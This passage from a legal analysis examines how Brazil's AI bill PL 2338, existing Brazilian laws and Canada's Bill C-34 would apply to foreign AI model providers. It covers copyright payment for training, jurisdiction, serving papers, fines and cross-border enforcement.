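After release, the provider of a general-purpose model would have further duties if the model carried "systemic risk", a condition Gomes added in November 2024 to limit who had these obligations. The bill defines systemic risk as potential adverse effects of a general-purpose and generative system with a significant impact on fundamental rights. A foreign provider would find this much harder to apply than a threshold for computing power or user numbers. If its model met the definition, the provider would have to write technical documentation and instructions that companies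 using the model can understand. Other articles cover identifying foreseeable risks to rights, the environment and the reliability of information, cooperating with other companies in the supply chain to the extent of the provider's own role, and reporting serious incidents. Several senators proposed limiting the general-purpose duties to high-risk uses, but Gomes rejected their amendments because the text already limited the duties to systemic risk. The provider would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material it had used and pay for that material, whether or not its model carried systemic risk.

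### Paying for training done abroad

The copyright rules are the hardest part of the bill to apply abroad, because a company can train a model anywhere. *Indicação 76/2026* (Gandelman, 2026) reproduces the five articles concerned. Under Article 65, an AI agent that uses protected content for data mining, training or development must pay the rights holders, who can negotiate collectively or individually and can choose to charge nothing. The bill sets no price, but the payment must take account of the company's size and how far the model's output competes with the original works. A large provider whose chatbot draws readers away from a newspaper by answering questions from its reporting should therefore expect to pay more than a start-up that trains a spelling checker on the same articles.

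Article 64 also lets rights holders forbid the use of their work. If they do so only after training, they can still claim damages for the earlier use. The main exception covers data mining by research institutions, museums, public archives and libraries, but not those linked to a for-profit AI supplier. A commercial provider therefore couldn't avoid payment by having a research institute it controls collect the data.

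Suppose a company copies a Recife newspaper's archive to a server in Virginia, trains a model on it in Texas and then opens a chatbot to users in Brazil. The articles leave unclear whether the company owes the newspaper anything, because they don't mention where the copying or training takes place.

The company would argue that copyright is territorial. Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, protection depends on the law of the country where the owner claims it. Courts have usually taken this to mean that each country's law governs copying on its own territory. American law would then decide whether the newspaper could object to the copies in Virginia and Texas, and Article 65 would apply only to training in Brazil. But a São Paulo start-up that trained its model at home would then have to pay while its much larger American competitors would not, a result Brazil's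 Congress is very unlikely to have wanted.

The newspaper would answer that payment is a condition of selling in Brazil. The bill defines a developer as someone who develops a system intending to put it on the market or into service, and it exempts development before that point. A foreign provider's duties under the bill therefore start when it offers the model, after most of the training is over. A duty to pay for training at that stage makes sense only if it doesn't matter where the training took place. The EU AI Act takes a similar approach in its preamble, under which companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market should follow EU copyright law wherever they trained it.

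A rights holder might argue that payment is owed even if the chatbot isn't available in Brazil. Article 65 limits who can receive payment by where the rights holder lives, so on its wording the Recife newspaper could claim payment from a company that offers its model only in Japan. A court would probably reject this argument, since the rights holder's location would be the case's only connection to Brazil.

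The market-access argument seems the best of these, but it rests on inference. A sentence in Article 65 extending the article to any system offered in Brazil, wherever it was trained, would settle most of the dispute.

Brazilian copyright law could also cover a model trained abroad if its weights contain copies of the newspaper's articles. Somebody who downloads the weights in Recife would then be making a copy in Brazil, wherever the model was trained. Courts disagree about whether weights contain copies. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not store copies of the photographs used to train it, while a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that this was a form of copying. Even the Munich approach wouldn't help the newspaper much against a chatbot whose weights never leave California, because the newspaper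 would have to show that the chatbot reproduced its articles for users in Brazil.

Any of these theories would be difficult to prove, because only the company knows what it trained on. Article 62 requires developers to publish a summary of the protected content they used, subject to trade secrets and to later regulations. If the regulations allowed a summary as general as "publicly available news sites", the Recife newspaper could not tell whether it had a claim.

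Under the bill, providers would owe payment for AI training only to rights holders who live in Brazil or in countries that give Brazilians equivalent protection. The United States has no comparable statutory payment, so a Californian provider would probably owe money to a newspaper in Recife but not to one in Los Angeles. This would limit the cost for foreign developers, but it may lead to a challenge under the Berne Convention, which generally requires member countries to treat each other's authors like their own.

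The Chamber may remove these articles. Gandelman, who chairs the copyright committee of the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers, warned in July 2026 that deputies were discussing whether to delete all or part of the section. In early November Caldero still described the bill as requiring payment. Deleting the section would not legalise unpaid training, because Brazil's 1998 copyright law would still require permission for most copying. The courts would have to work out what that law means for copies made abroad. The newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* had already sued OpenAI in Brazil in August 2025 over the use of its articles.

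### Laws that already apply to foreign services

Article 11 of the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 internet law, applies when a company collects, stores or processes personal data or communications in Brazil. It covers a company based abroad if that company offers its service to the Brazilian public or if another company in the same group has an establishment in Brazil. When a teenager in Recife types a message to such a company's chatbot, the collection happens in Brazil, so the company must follow Brazilian law on privacy and the secrecy of communications even if it stores the message in Oregon. Google and Meta have Brazilian subsidiaries, so Article 11 would cover them even if they meant a new chatbot only for Americans, as long as it collected data in Brazil.

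The Supreme Federal Court, Brazil's highest court, strengthened this article in February 2023 when it held that Brazilian authorities could demand user data directly from technology companies abroad and did not always have to use Brazil's legal assistance treaty with the United States. Article 11 could also partly make up for the AI bill's lack of a territorial clause, since it requires foreign companies to respect "Brazilian legislation" when they handle data from Brazil. A regulator might argue that this would include the AI law. The argument would work for the bill's rules on personal data, but it seems weak for requirements to test a model or write technical documentation.

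Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, goes further. Under Article 3, it applies regardless of where a company has its headquarters or keeps its data if any one of three conditions is met:

- the company processes the data in Brazil;
- it processes the data in order to offer goods or services to people in Brazil, or in order to process data about people who are there;
- it collected the data in Brazil.

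The last condition is broad because data counts as collected in Brazil if the person it concerns was there when it was collected. The LGPD would therefore apply to the Texas developer with no foreign customers, which Canada's Bill C-36 might or might not cover, if its training data included a blog post by someone in Recife at the time. The developer usually won't know where the people on millions of web pages were when it collected their data, and it may never hear from a Brazilian regulator.

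The LGPD's weak point is that even when it applies, companies have made it hard for users to exercise their right to object to some uses of their data. Data Privacy Brasil, which campaigns on digital rights, complains in its *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) that X, LinkedIn and Meta changed their terms and privacy policies to use personal data for AI training by default, and justified this as a legitimate interest. The data protection authority temporarily stopped Meta from doing so in 2024. Data Privacy Brasil wants the AI bill to include a separate right to object to training. Such a right would be easiest to use against a company where the person has an account, because someone whose blog a Texan developer has copied may never find out.

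Brazil's 1990 consumer code applies to sales and services to consumers and expressly includes foreign suppliers. Services must be provided for remuneration, but the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for most non-constitutional matters, has held that indirect gain is enough. A free chatbot can therefore qualify if its owner profits from it in another way. Consumers harmed by a defective service don't have to prove that the supplier was negligent, and when several companies caused the harm, they can claim the full amount from any of them.

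Suppose a Recife company sells a homework app that runs on a Californian model, and the app tells a child to mix two cleaning products that give off poisonous gas. The family could sue the Recife company, the model's provider or both. When a company builds another company's part into its product or service, the code makes both companies jointly liable. Whether a model that stays on a Californian server counts as such a part is an open question, but the wording fits reasonably well.

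Brazilian courts have sometimes applied this idea to hold one company in a corporate group responsible for another's product. In 2000 the Superior Court of Justice held Panasonic's Brazilian company responsible for a faulty video camera that a customer had bought in Miami, partly because the company benefited from a worldwide brand. By the same reasoning, Google's Brazilian subsidiary might be held responsible for a Gemini answer even though a different company trained the model.

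Law 15.211/2025, known as the ECA Digital, is the newest of these laws and the closest Brazilian equivalent to C-34. It has protected children and teenagers online since March 2026. It covers digital products and services aimed at minors in Brazil or that minors there are likely to use, wherever the company develops, sells or operates them. Likely use depends on how attractive the service is to minors, how easily they can access it and how much risk it poses to them. A general chatbot that helps with homework and can also role-play as a friend should meet all three criteria. A provider whose terms of service limit its chatbot to adults could still be covered if teenagers use it.

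The ECA Digital requires companies to design their services to prevent harms such as encouragement of self-harm. Of Brazil's current laws, it most directly addresses the case of the teenager who got dangerous advice. Its basic duties apply regardless of how many users a service has, so the Korean companion app could be covered if teenagers in São Paulo were likely to use it. The one duty with a threshold is regular public reporting, which starts at one million registered users under 18 who connect from Brazil. The law also requires foreign companies to have a legal representative in Brazil.

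These laws cover harm to consumers, personal data and children, but none of them requires a provider to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release. If PL 2338 fails, a provider could still be liable for bad advice its chatbot gives to a user in Brazil, but there would be no general AI law under which anyone in Brazil could request its safety documentation.

### Apps, APIs, other firms' products and open weights

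The supply route affects the AI bill more than it affects the data protection law. The table shows the most natural reading of each.

| Supply route | PL 2338 | Laws in force |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's own app | The provider is a developer and has placed the system on the Brazilian market | All four apply to the provider |
| API | The provider is probably a developer; its Brazilian customer is a deployer, a developer or both | The LGPD can cover both companies; consumers can sue the customer and probably the provider; the ECA Digital mainly covers the customer |
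| Another firm's product | The firm selling in Brazil is a developer; the model's provider may be too remote | Similar to an API, with a weaker link to the model's provider |
| Open weights | The provider is a developer even though it charges nothing; a download site may be a distributor | The LGPD may cover the training; the other laws mostly cover whoever runs the model for others |

Selling API access to a Brazilian business probably counts as placing a system on the Brazilian market. The definition refers to "users" without limiting them to the public, and it would be odd to exclude a clinic that paid for access. The drafters also had API access in mind, because the bill defines an API and describes a general-purpose system as one that companies can build into other systems. Unlike C-34, PL 2338 doesn't require that the public be able to converse with the system.

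The Munich company's bookkeeping program is a harder case. If the company sells it to a shop in Recife, the company is a developer in Brazil because it has put an AI system on the Brazilian market under its own brand. A regulator could argue that the Californian provider's model also reached the Brazilian market, inside the program. The provider would answer that it placed the model only on the German market, and that any duty to cooperate with the Munich company depends on whether the law applies to the provider. A territorial clause that covered models inside products sold in Brazil would settle this. The question hardly matters for OpenAI's models in Microsoft's Copilot, because OpenAI also offers its own app in Brazil.

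The bill applies to open weights more readily than C-34 does, because its definition of a developer includes companies that release systems for free. Meta would be a developer of a Llama model if it made the files available to people in Brazil. The bill lets regulators create simpler rules for "open and free standards and formats" unless they are high-risk, but it doesn't specify whether model weights count as standards or formats. A senator had proposed fully exempting open standards and formats, along with scientific research. Gomes rejected the amendment because the bill already had a broad exemption for research.

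A website that hosts model files might be a distributor, since it makes systems available for others to deploy. The bill exempts services that only provide infrastructure for storing and transporting data, and the site could argue that it is one of them. That argument becomes weaker the more the site helps people find, compare and run models. The bill also exempts private use, so none of this affects someone in Brazil who runs a downloaded model at home for fun.

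### When only the Brazilian deployer is within reach

If a clinic in Recife used a foreign chatbot to decide which patients need to see a doctor first, this would very likely be one of the uses the AI bill treats as high-risk, because the system would influence medical care. Patients would have the right to have the system's recommendation explained, to contest it and to have a human review it. They would take these requests to the clinic because they would never have dealt with the provider.

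The clinic can arrange the human review by having a nurse look at the case again. Explaining the result is harder, because the clinic knows what the patient typed but not why the model ranked chest pain below a sprained ankle. In November 2024 Gomes divided the duties between developers and deployers according to their roles, so the clinic should not have to do the provider's work. But if the provider ignores the law, the clinic still lacks the information it needs to explain the result. A regulator can order the clinic to stop using the system far more easily than order a company in California to explain it.

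The clinic might also take on more duties by changing the system's purpose. Under Article 18, substantial changes to a system, including changes to its purpose, can alter a company's role. Three senators proposed excluding cases where only the purpose changes, but Gomes refused because a new purpose can by itself make a system riskier. If the clinic uses a general assistant for triage even though the provider's terms forbid medical use, a regulator could reasonably treat the clinic as the developer of a triage system. The clinic would then have to meet a developer's documentation and testing duties even though it cannot inspect the model.

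Existing law similarly places risks on deployers. Under the LGPD, the clinic is the "controller" of its patients' data because it decides how the data is used, and a provider that only processes the messages on the clinic's instructions is an "operator". The clinic needs a lawful way to send the data to California, such as the standard contract clauses that the data protection authority published in 2024. If the provider refuses to sign them and the clinic has no other legal basis for the transfer, the clinic has to find another supplier or send no personal data.

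Joint liability under the consumer code can be more expensive. The family in the homework-app case could collect all its damages from the Recife company, which would then have to recover the provider's share from the provider. Their contract might limit the provider's liability to a few months of fees and send disputes to a court or arbitrator in California. Those terms wouldn't bind the family, but a Brazilian court may well enforce them between two businesses. The Recife company could then recover nothing from the provider, even though the provider's model produced the dangerous answer.

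The copyright articles might add another risk for Brazilian companies that deploy foreign models. Article 65 makes an "AI agent" pay if it uses protected content for mining, training or development. Deployers count as AI agents, and "development" in this part of the bill includes applying a system. A rights holder who couldn't collect from a foreign provider might therefore sue a Brazilian company for running the provider's model. The company would have a good defence if it never used the protected content itself, but a weaker one if its chatbot looked up newspaper articles and summarised them for customers. If the Chamber wants foreign providers to bear the cost of training, it should limit Article 65 to the company that did the training.

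Still, regulating deployers puts some indirect pressure on foreign providers, as Bill C-36 would in Canada, because a provider that won't supply the documents its customers need may lose those customers to a competitor. A single clinic in Recife can't negotiate with a company the size of Google, but Brazil's federal government or a large bank might be able to.

### Narrower bills in the Chamber

The Chamber is also considering smaller bills that could pass separately from PL 2338. Its science and technology committee approved one on consumer rights and AI on 23 June 2026. According to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026), the text by deputy David Soares combines three earlier proposals. Companies would have to tell consumers clearly when they are dealing with an AI system or seeing AI-generated content, and explain in plain language what the algorithms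 are for. A consumer refused a loan by an algorithm could ask for the criteria and then for a human to review the decision. The bill would also ban algorithmic discrimination and provide for audits.

TeleSíntese mentions no special rule for foreign suppliers. The bill would probably still bind them if it relied on the consumer code's definition of a supplier, which includes foreign companies. OpenAI would then have to tell ChatGPT users in Recife that they were talking to a machine.

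A right to have personal data deleted would be much harder for foreign providers to comply with. Consumers could ask a company to remove their data, except credit records, from the databases it uses to train or run AI systems. A provider can delete a stored conversation fairly easily, but it can't readily remove that conversation from a model it has already trained. The bill's reference to databases suggests that it wouldn't have to. Regulators could still insist that providers leave the data out of their next model. A foreign provider would then have to track Brazilian deletion requests across training runs or stop training on its Brazilian users' conversations.

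Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial* reports that the same committee approved PL 6706/25, a bill to amend the Marco Civil. The bill would extend the rules on protecting and processing data to data used by AI systems. The LGPD already covers personal data in AI systems, so the bill may change little in substance. But because it would amend the Marco Civil, it could apply to foreign companies under Article 11, without the doubts that surround PL 2338.

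## Serving, ordering and fining a company with no local office

Suppose a Californian company runs a popular chatbot and has many customers in Canada and Brazil but no office in either country. A fifteen-year-old in Winnipeg tells the chatbot about plans for suicide, and it continues the conversation when it should have stopped and given a crisis line number. The same thing happens in Recife. Assume that Bill C-34 has become law and that a regulator in each country wants to act.

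Each regulator has to deliver its papers to the company, establish its authority, order a change or impose a fine, and collect the money. Brazil has better tools for delivering papers and finding somebody local to pay the fine. Canada's bill allows much larger fines but does less to help the regulator collect them.

### Delivering the papers

Service is the formal delivery of legal documents. It matters because a company that never received proper notice can ask a court to set aside a decision against it, and foreign courts check the notice before they enforce the decision.

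Brazil's ECA Digital requires foreign providers to have a legal representative in the country, so that there is somebody to serve. According to the law firm Demarest's *Cartilha ECA Digital* (2026), the representative must have authority to receive papers in court and administrative proceedings, and must answer to public authorities. The federal government's *FAQ ECA Digital*, on gov.br, describes this requirement as applying to every digital services company operating in Brazil. That is slightly too broad, but the requirement covers a popular chatbot, because minors are likely to use it.

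The Supreme Federal Court created a similar duty in June 2025, in a ruling on when platforms are liable for what their users post. The duty is meant to ensure that court decisions can be carried out, according to the court's summary, *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros*. Several parties asked for clarification, and on 17 June 2026 the court unanimously settled their requests and made the ruling final immediately (Coutinho, 2026, *STF dá 60 dias para plataformas se adequarem às novas regras*).

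The final text, which a federal appeals court reproduced in TRF6's *Informativo N. 074/2026* (2026), is demanding. Providers of internet applications that operate in Brazil must have a seat and a representative there and put the contact details on their sites. The representative must be a legal entity based in Brazil, so a lawyer with a power of attorney is not enough. It needs full powers to:

- answer to courts and administrative authorities;
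- tell the authorities how the service works, including its moderation, advertising and profiling of users;
- carry out court orders;
- answer for fines and other financial penalties that the foreign company incurs.

This applies less clearly to a company that runs only a chatbot, because the ruling concerns third-party content, while a chatbot's answers come from the provider's own model. But the paragraph on representatives refers to internet applications in general, which the Marco Civil defines broadly enough to include a chatbot.

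The same uncertainty applies to a presidential decree. Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 12.975, de 20 de maio de 2026* (2026) rewrote the regulations under the Marco Civil, and the law firm BMA's *Novas regras do Marco Civil da Internet entram em vigor* (2026) lists having a legal representative among the duties in force since 20 July. The law firm TozziniFreire's bulletin *Novos decretos responsabilidade de plataformas digitais* counts generative AI services among the businesses covered, but only as an example of providers that carry third-party content. The Californian company could argue that it carries none, but that argument would be weaker if its chatbot quoted web search results or let users publish their own versions of the bot.

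A company might also object that a Brazilian president can use a decree only to implement a statute, and that the Marco Civil doesn't mention representatives. This objection is harder to sustain because the Supreme Federal Court, in its final text, calls on Congress to legislate but acknowledges the executive's power to regulate in the meantime. The objection may matter little in the Recife case, because the ECA Digital is a statute and its duty doesn't depend on third-party content.

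A company willing to ignore Brazilian law can also ignore the duty to appoint a representative. Brazil responds by blocking the service, as the Supreme Federal Court did in 2024 when X had no representative in the country.

A foreign company that has a Brazilian office but no formal representative may still be served through that office. The code of civil procedure presumes that the manager of a foreign company's branch is authorized to accept papers in any lawsuit. OpenAI could therefore be served at its São Paulo office, although it might dispute that the office is legally a branch.

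If a U.S. developer has neither an office nor a representative in Brazil, a Brazilian court normally has to send it court papers through official channels in the United States, which can take months. In February 2025 a federal judge in Florida found that the video platform Rumble and Trump Media did not have to follow orders from a Brazilian Supreme Court justice, because the orders had not reached them in the way the treaties require. The orders still had effect in Brazil but could not be enforced in Florida.

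### Canada's "resource person"

Bill C-34 requires a company to provide a "resource person" for its chatbot's users, but not to appoint a representative in Canada. Under section 57 of the House of Commons of Canada text, this person hears users' concerns, directs them to places that can help, such as the Digital Safety Commission or the company's complaints system, and explains how that system works. Users must be able to identify the person and find the contact details easily. The section doesn't require the person to live in Canada, have any authority within the company or accept legal documents, so a help desk worker in another country could fill the role.

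Section 112 of the bill leaves the cabinet to decide by regulation how the Commission may serve documents, how it proves service, and when a document counts as served. The cabinet could, for example, allow service by email to the resource person's published address and treat the message as delivered after five days. It would have more trouble using this power to make companies appoint a Canadian agent, because a duty to appoint someone to receive documents is different from a rule about how to deliver them.

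Section 112 also covers only the part of the bill on penalties. The Commission issues orders to comply under section 81, which is outside that part, so it would presumably have to set out how to serve them in its own rules of procedure.

A company that receives a notice of violation can pay, contest it or negotiate. If it does none of these in time, the bill treats it as having committed the violation, and the penalty in the notice becomes a debt. The Californian company could therefore lose without a hearing if it deleted an email containing the notice. It would then have good reason to argue that the email was not valid service, and a court would look closely at whether the regulations gave it a fair chance to respond.

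The Hague Service Convention, the main treaty on delivering legal papers abroad, probably doesn't cover a regulator's fine, because it applies only to civil and commercial matters. In practice the Commission would send a letter and an email to the company in California, and a large company would almost certainly respond through Canadian lawyers. The difficult cases are small companies that give no address.

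The House of Commons heritage committee could still add a duty like Brazil's to the bill, and the addition would be short. The minister, Marc Miller, has repeatedly said he is open to amendments, though MediaPolicy.ca comments that ministers rarely mean it.

### Whether Canada has authority over the company

Once served, the company can argue that the matter has too little to do with Canada. Canadian courts decide this with the real and substantial connection test, which they use both for lawsuits against defendants based elsewhere and for statutes that don't specify how far they reach.

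For lawsuits, the leading case is *Club Resorts v. Van Breda* (2012), in which the Supreme Court of Canada dealt with Canadians injured at resorts in Cuba. In a claim for wrongful injury, any of four facts will normally give a province's courts authority:

- the defendant lives or has its legal home in the province;
- the defendant carries on business there;
- the wrong happened there;
- somebody made a contract connected with the dispute there.

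The defendant can try to show that the connection is too weak in its case. The court also warned that carrying on business in a province requires some actual presence there, such as an office or regular visits, and that a website people can open from the province isn't enough. This seems to help a company with only an app in Canada, but the court expressly left open when online trade could count as presence.

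Later cases have mostly gone against online companies. In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), a small technology company in British Columbia had sued a former distributor, Datalink, for passing off its products and misusing its trade secrets. Datalink left the province, ignored court orders and kept selling online from an unknown location. Google removed hundreds of Datalink's pages from its Canadian search results, but Datalink moved its material to new pages. A judge then ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its search results worldwide.

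Google had done nothing wrong and was not a party to the original lawsuit, but the British Columbia courts found that they had authority over it because it carried on business there by selling advertising and providing search results. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court of Canada, Google no longer disputed this and objected only to the order's worldwide scope. It lost seven to two. The majority reasoned that the internet has no borders and that an order limited to Canada would not have stopped the harm, since most of Datalink's sales were outside the country.

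A chatbot company that takes monthly payments from people in Winnipeg carries on business in Manitoba at least as clearly as Google did in British Columbia. But Google is unusually easy to reach because it also has Canadian offices. In the Supreme Court, Google did not contest the British Columbia courts' authority over it, so the case carries less weight on that point than on worldwide orders.

Canadian news publishers, including the *Toronto Star*, the *Globe and Mail* and the CBC, sued OpenAI in Ontario in November 2024 for using their articles to train its models. OpenAI argued that the case didn't belong there because the training took place outside Canada. In November 2025 the Ontario Superior Court of Justice allowed the lawsuit to go ahead in the province. The publishers had claimed both copyright infringement and breach of their websites' terms of use, so they could tie the case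 to Ontario through a contract as well as through OpenAI's business with customers there. The ruling concerns only where the case can be heard, so OpenAI could still win by persuading the court that Canadian copyright law doesn't cover copying in another country.

Regulators have relied on the same test. Clearview AI, a company in New York, copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sold police forces a tool for searching them. It stopped offering the tool in Canada in July 2020, during an investigation by four privacy commissioners. In December 2021 the commissioners of British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec ordered it to stop collecting images of people in their provinces and to delete those it had. Clearview challenged the orders in court, arguing that the commissioners had no authority over an American company with no Canadian customers.

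The Supreme Court of British Columbia rejected Clearview's argument on jurisdiction in December 2024, and Alberta's Court of King's Bench did the same in May 2025. Clearview had offered its tool to police in both provinces, and its database depended on photographs of people who lived there. The Alberta judge did agree with Clearview that the province's limits on using publicly available information were too strict under the constitutional right to freedom of expression. Both courts are trial courts, so their rulings carry less weight than an appeal court's.

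The Clearview cases are most directly relevant to companies that train models on web data, because collecting residents' information counted as part of Clearview's connection to Canada. The cases don't cover the developer in Texas with no Canadian business, because Clearview had once had customers in Canada.

The federal privacy commissioner opened an investigation into ChatGPT in April 2023 after a complaint that OpenAI had collected personal information without consent, and the commissioners of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta joined the next month. Under PIPEDA, the federal commissioner can only recommend changes and then ask the Federal Court for an order, while the three provincial commissioners can issue orders themselves. C-34 and C-36 would let the new federal commission issue orders and impose penalties.

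C-34 should lead to fewer arguments about a company's connection to Canada than PIPEDA has. Canada's Parliament can legislate for conduct abroad if it does so clearly, and the bill's test of public access in Canada is fairly clear. A court might still hesitate to apply the bill to a Korean-only chatbot with a handful of Canadian users. The Californian company would have little chance of winning this argument, because it has a large Canadian business and a teenager in Winnipeg was harmed.

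### Getting evidence and giving orders

Before giving an order, the Commission would want to see the chatbot's logs and the company's safety tests. Section 73 gives it the powers of a superior court to summon witnesses and demand documents, and section 80 lets its inspectors require documents from anybody who has them. Neither section is limited to people in Canada. In 2018, the British Columbia Court of Appeal similarly held that a judge could order Craigslist, an American classified-ads site with only an online presence in the province, to give records to the police.

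An inspector with a warrant can enter a place in person or by remote access, but a Canadian justice of the peace can't authorise anyone to enter an office in San Francisco. Logging into a server there without consent would arguably break the same rule against acting on foreign territory. If the company refused to hand over its logs, the Commission would have to rely on what it could find out itself, for instance by testing the chatbot from Ottawa.

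Under section 81, the Commission needs only reasonable grounds to believe that an operator is breaking or has broken the law before it can order any measure that would ensure compliance. For example, it might order the Californian company to make its chatbot detect messages about suicide and to report on how well the detection works.

Section 82 lets the Commission turn such an order into a Federal Court order by filing a certified copy, without having to argue the case again before a judge. *Canada is Regulating the Internet*, a bulletin from the law firm Torkin Manes, lists this among the new regulator's main powers. A company that disobeys can then be in contempt of court, for which the Federal Court can impose fines, take control of property or imprison people.

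All of those sanctions take place in Canada, so they would concern a company only if its executives planned to go there. An executive who knowingly helped the company defy the order could face a contempt hearing while in Toronto for a conference, much as the French officer faced trial once the *Lotus* had docked.

A settlement may therefore be the most realistic outcome. Section 94 lets a company give the Commission an undertaking, which can include conditions and a payment. The company carries it out voluntarily, so the Commission needs no help from an American court. The company also avoids a formal finding, though the Commission can publish the terms, and breaking them is an offence.

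Brazilian judges commonly address an order to the foreign company's local affiliate and add a fine for each day of delay. Facebook has often faced such orders. In MPF's *Parecer nº 0944/2020* (2020), federal prosecutors defended a daily fine against Facebook in a criminal investigation that sought data on people who had been in certain places at a certain time. They argued that it was enough for one member of the corporate group to be established in Brazil, even if the head office was elsewhere.

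Brazilian courts have given different reasons for holding a local company answerable for its foreign parent. *Perfil dos litígios envolvendo a internet no Brasil* (2019), a study by the Brazilian internet research institute IRIS, sorted the decisions by their reasoning. Some used Article 11 of the Marco Civil, some used consumer law, and others held that the local company appeared to the public to be the same business as the foreign one. Some gave only generic reasons, and a few judges decided that the local company was the wrong defendant. An AI provider with a Brazilian subsidiary can expect the subsidiary to receive orders meant for the parent, though some objections may succeed.

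### How large the fines could be

Bill C-34 has two kinds of fine. The Commission can impose an administrative monetary penalty for any violation, up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater. A criminal court can impose a fine for offences such as defying an order, obstructing an inspector or lying to the Commission. The maximum is C$20 million or 5% if prosecutors use the more serious procedure, and C$15 million or 4% if they use the simpler one. The authorities have to choose between a penalty and a prosecution for the same act.

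Under Section 4, if the company belongs to a group, these percentages apply to the revenue of the whole group, meaning companies that are wholly owned within it or that share consolidated accounts. A penalty over the Gemini chatbot would therefore depend on all the revenue of Google's parent, Alphabet, including from advertising, cloud computing and YouTube. Microsoft owns a large minority stake in OpenAI, but its revenue would not count towards a penalty against OpenAI as long as the two don't consolidate their accounts.

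Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338, limits fines to 2% of a company's or group's revenue in Brazil, with a cap of R$50 million for each violation. The data protection law has the same limits. The Marco Civil allows fines of up to 10% of the group's Brazilian revenue with no fixed cap, and the ECA Digital allows 10% but caps the fine at R$50 million for each violation.

Suppose the Californian company has global revenue of C$40 billion, including C$800 million from Canada and R$4 billion from Brazil.

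| Law | Maximum fine | For this company |
|---|---|---|
| C-34, penalty from the Commission | Greater of C$10 million and 3% of global revenue | C$1.2 billion |
| C-34, offence, more serious procedure | Greater of C$20 million and 5% of global revenue | C$2 billion |
| PL 2338 | 2% of Brazilian revenue, up to R$50 million per violation | R$50 million |
| Marco Civil | 10% of Brazilian revenue | R$400 million |
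| ECA Digital | 10% of Brazilian revenue, up to R$50 million per violation | R$50 million |

The Canadian penalty could reach one and a half times the company's annual revenue in Canada. Under PL 2338, the maximum fine would be 1.25% of its R$4 billion in Brazilian revenue, because 2% would be R$80 million but fines are capped at R$50 million. The cap limits the fine once Brazilian revenue exceeds R$2.5 billion, and above that level the maximum fine falls as a percentage of revenue as sales grow.

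A regulator under PL 2338 could impose fines totaling more than the cap by finding several violations. The total would depend, for example, on whether it counted a missing safety measure as one violation or as one for each version of the chatbot that lacked it.

Section 84 of C-34 settles this in the Commission's favour by making each day of a continuing violation a separate violation. In theory, the Californian company could owe C$12 billion after ten days, though a regulator is unlikely to seek that much. The Commission has to consider the nature of the violation, the company's record, what it gained and its ability to pay. The company is not liable if it shows that it took proper care to prevent the violation.

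Section 85 adds that a penalty is meant "to promote compliance with this Act and not to punish". This wording has a constitutional purpose, because the Commission can find a violation on a balance of probabilities, without a criminal trial, but the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms gives additional protections to anyone facing a truly penal sanction. In *Guindon v. Canada* (2015), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a penalty can be truly penal if it is out of proportion to what is needed for compliance. A company facing a C$1.2 billion penalty would surely argue that the amount was disproportionate.

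The Commission would also need to know the company's revenue. Many AI developers are private companies that don't publish full accounts. Section 104 lets the Commission demand the figures, and an operator that refuses commits an offence. But the fine for that offence is also a percentage of revenue, so without the figures a court might have to use estimates or the fixed amounts.

A maximum based on global revenue prevents a giant company from treating Canadian fines as a small business expense. But Canada is a medium-sized market, and a company facing a fine larger than its Canadian revenue may prefer to leave. Brazil's cap is low enough that a company earning R$4 billion a year could pay the maximum of R$50 million and carry on, unless the regulator also restricted the service.

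### Collecting from a company in the United States

An unpaid C-34 penalty is a debt to the Canadian state. The Commission can issue a certificate for the amount and register it with the Federal Court, which gives it the effect of a judgment. The government has three years to start proceedings for the debt. Canada can do all of this on its own, but if the company has no money there, the government's next step is to go to an American court to collect.

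That court would very probably refuse. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote for the US Supreme Court in 1825, in a case about a captured slave ship, that "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." The reasoning is that a fine is an exercise of a government's power over its own territory, so a court that collected one for another government would be doing that government's policing. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the same court said that whether a law is penal depends on whether its purpose is to punish an offence against the public or to give a remedy to an injured private person.

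Most American states, including California, have passed a uniform law on foreign money judgments that expressly excludes fines and penalties. Canadian courts apply much the same rule to American fines.

An American judge would treat the Canadian penalty as penal, although the Canadian government could argue otherwise because section 85 says the purpose isn't to punish. A public regulator imposes the penalty for breaking a public law, and the amount depends partly on the seriousness of the violation. The money goes to the Receiver General, who manages the government's funds, and not to anyone harmed by the violation. The debt would still be penal after the government registered it in the Federal Court.

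A fine can achieve little against a company that refuses to cooperate. France's data protection authority fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 and ordered it to stop collecting photographs of people in France. In 2023 the authority fined the company another €5.2 million for not complying.

Orders to change a service aren't much easier to enforce abroad than fines. After losing in the Supreme Court of Canada, Google asked a federal court in California to declare the *Equustek* order unenforceable in the United States. Equustek didn't defend the case. In November 2017 the judge granted a preliminary injunction, finding that the order conflicted with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for content that others create. The court made the injunction permanent the following month.

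Google then asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to lift the original order. The court refused in April 2018, reasoning that the American injunction did not make it illegal for Google to obey the Canadian order and only prevented anyone from enforcing that order in the United States. Google's American assets were therefore protected, but its Canadian business remained exposed to contempt proceedings. For a company with no Canadian business or assets, the American injunction would have been close to a complete defence.

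A chatbot provider might not get the same injunction as Google. Section 230 protects services that carry other people's content, and it is unsettled whether it also covers text written by a company's own model. The provider could also argue under the First Amendment that a foreign order about what its chatbot may say offends American free-speech principles, but that argument would be weak against an order to show a crisis line to a suicidal child.

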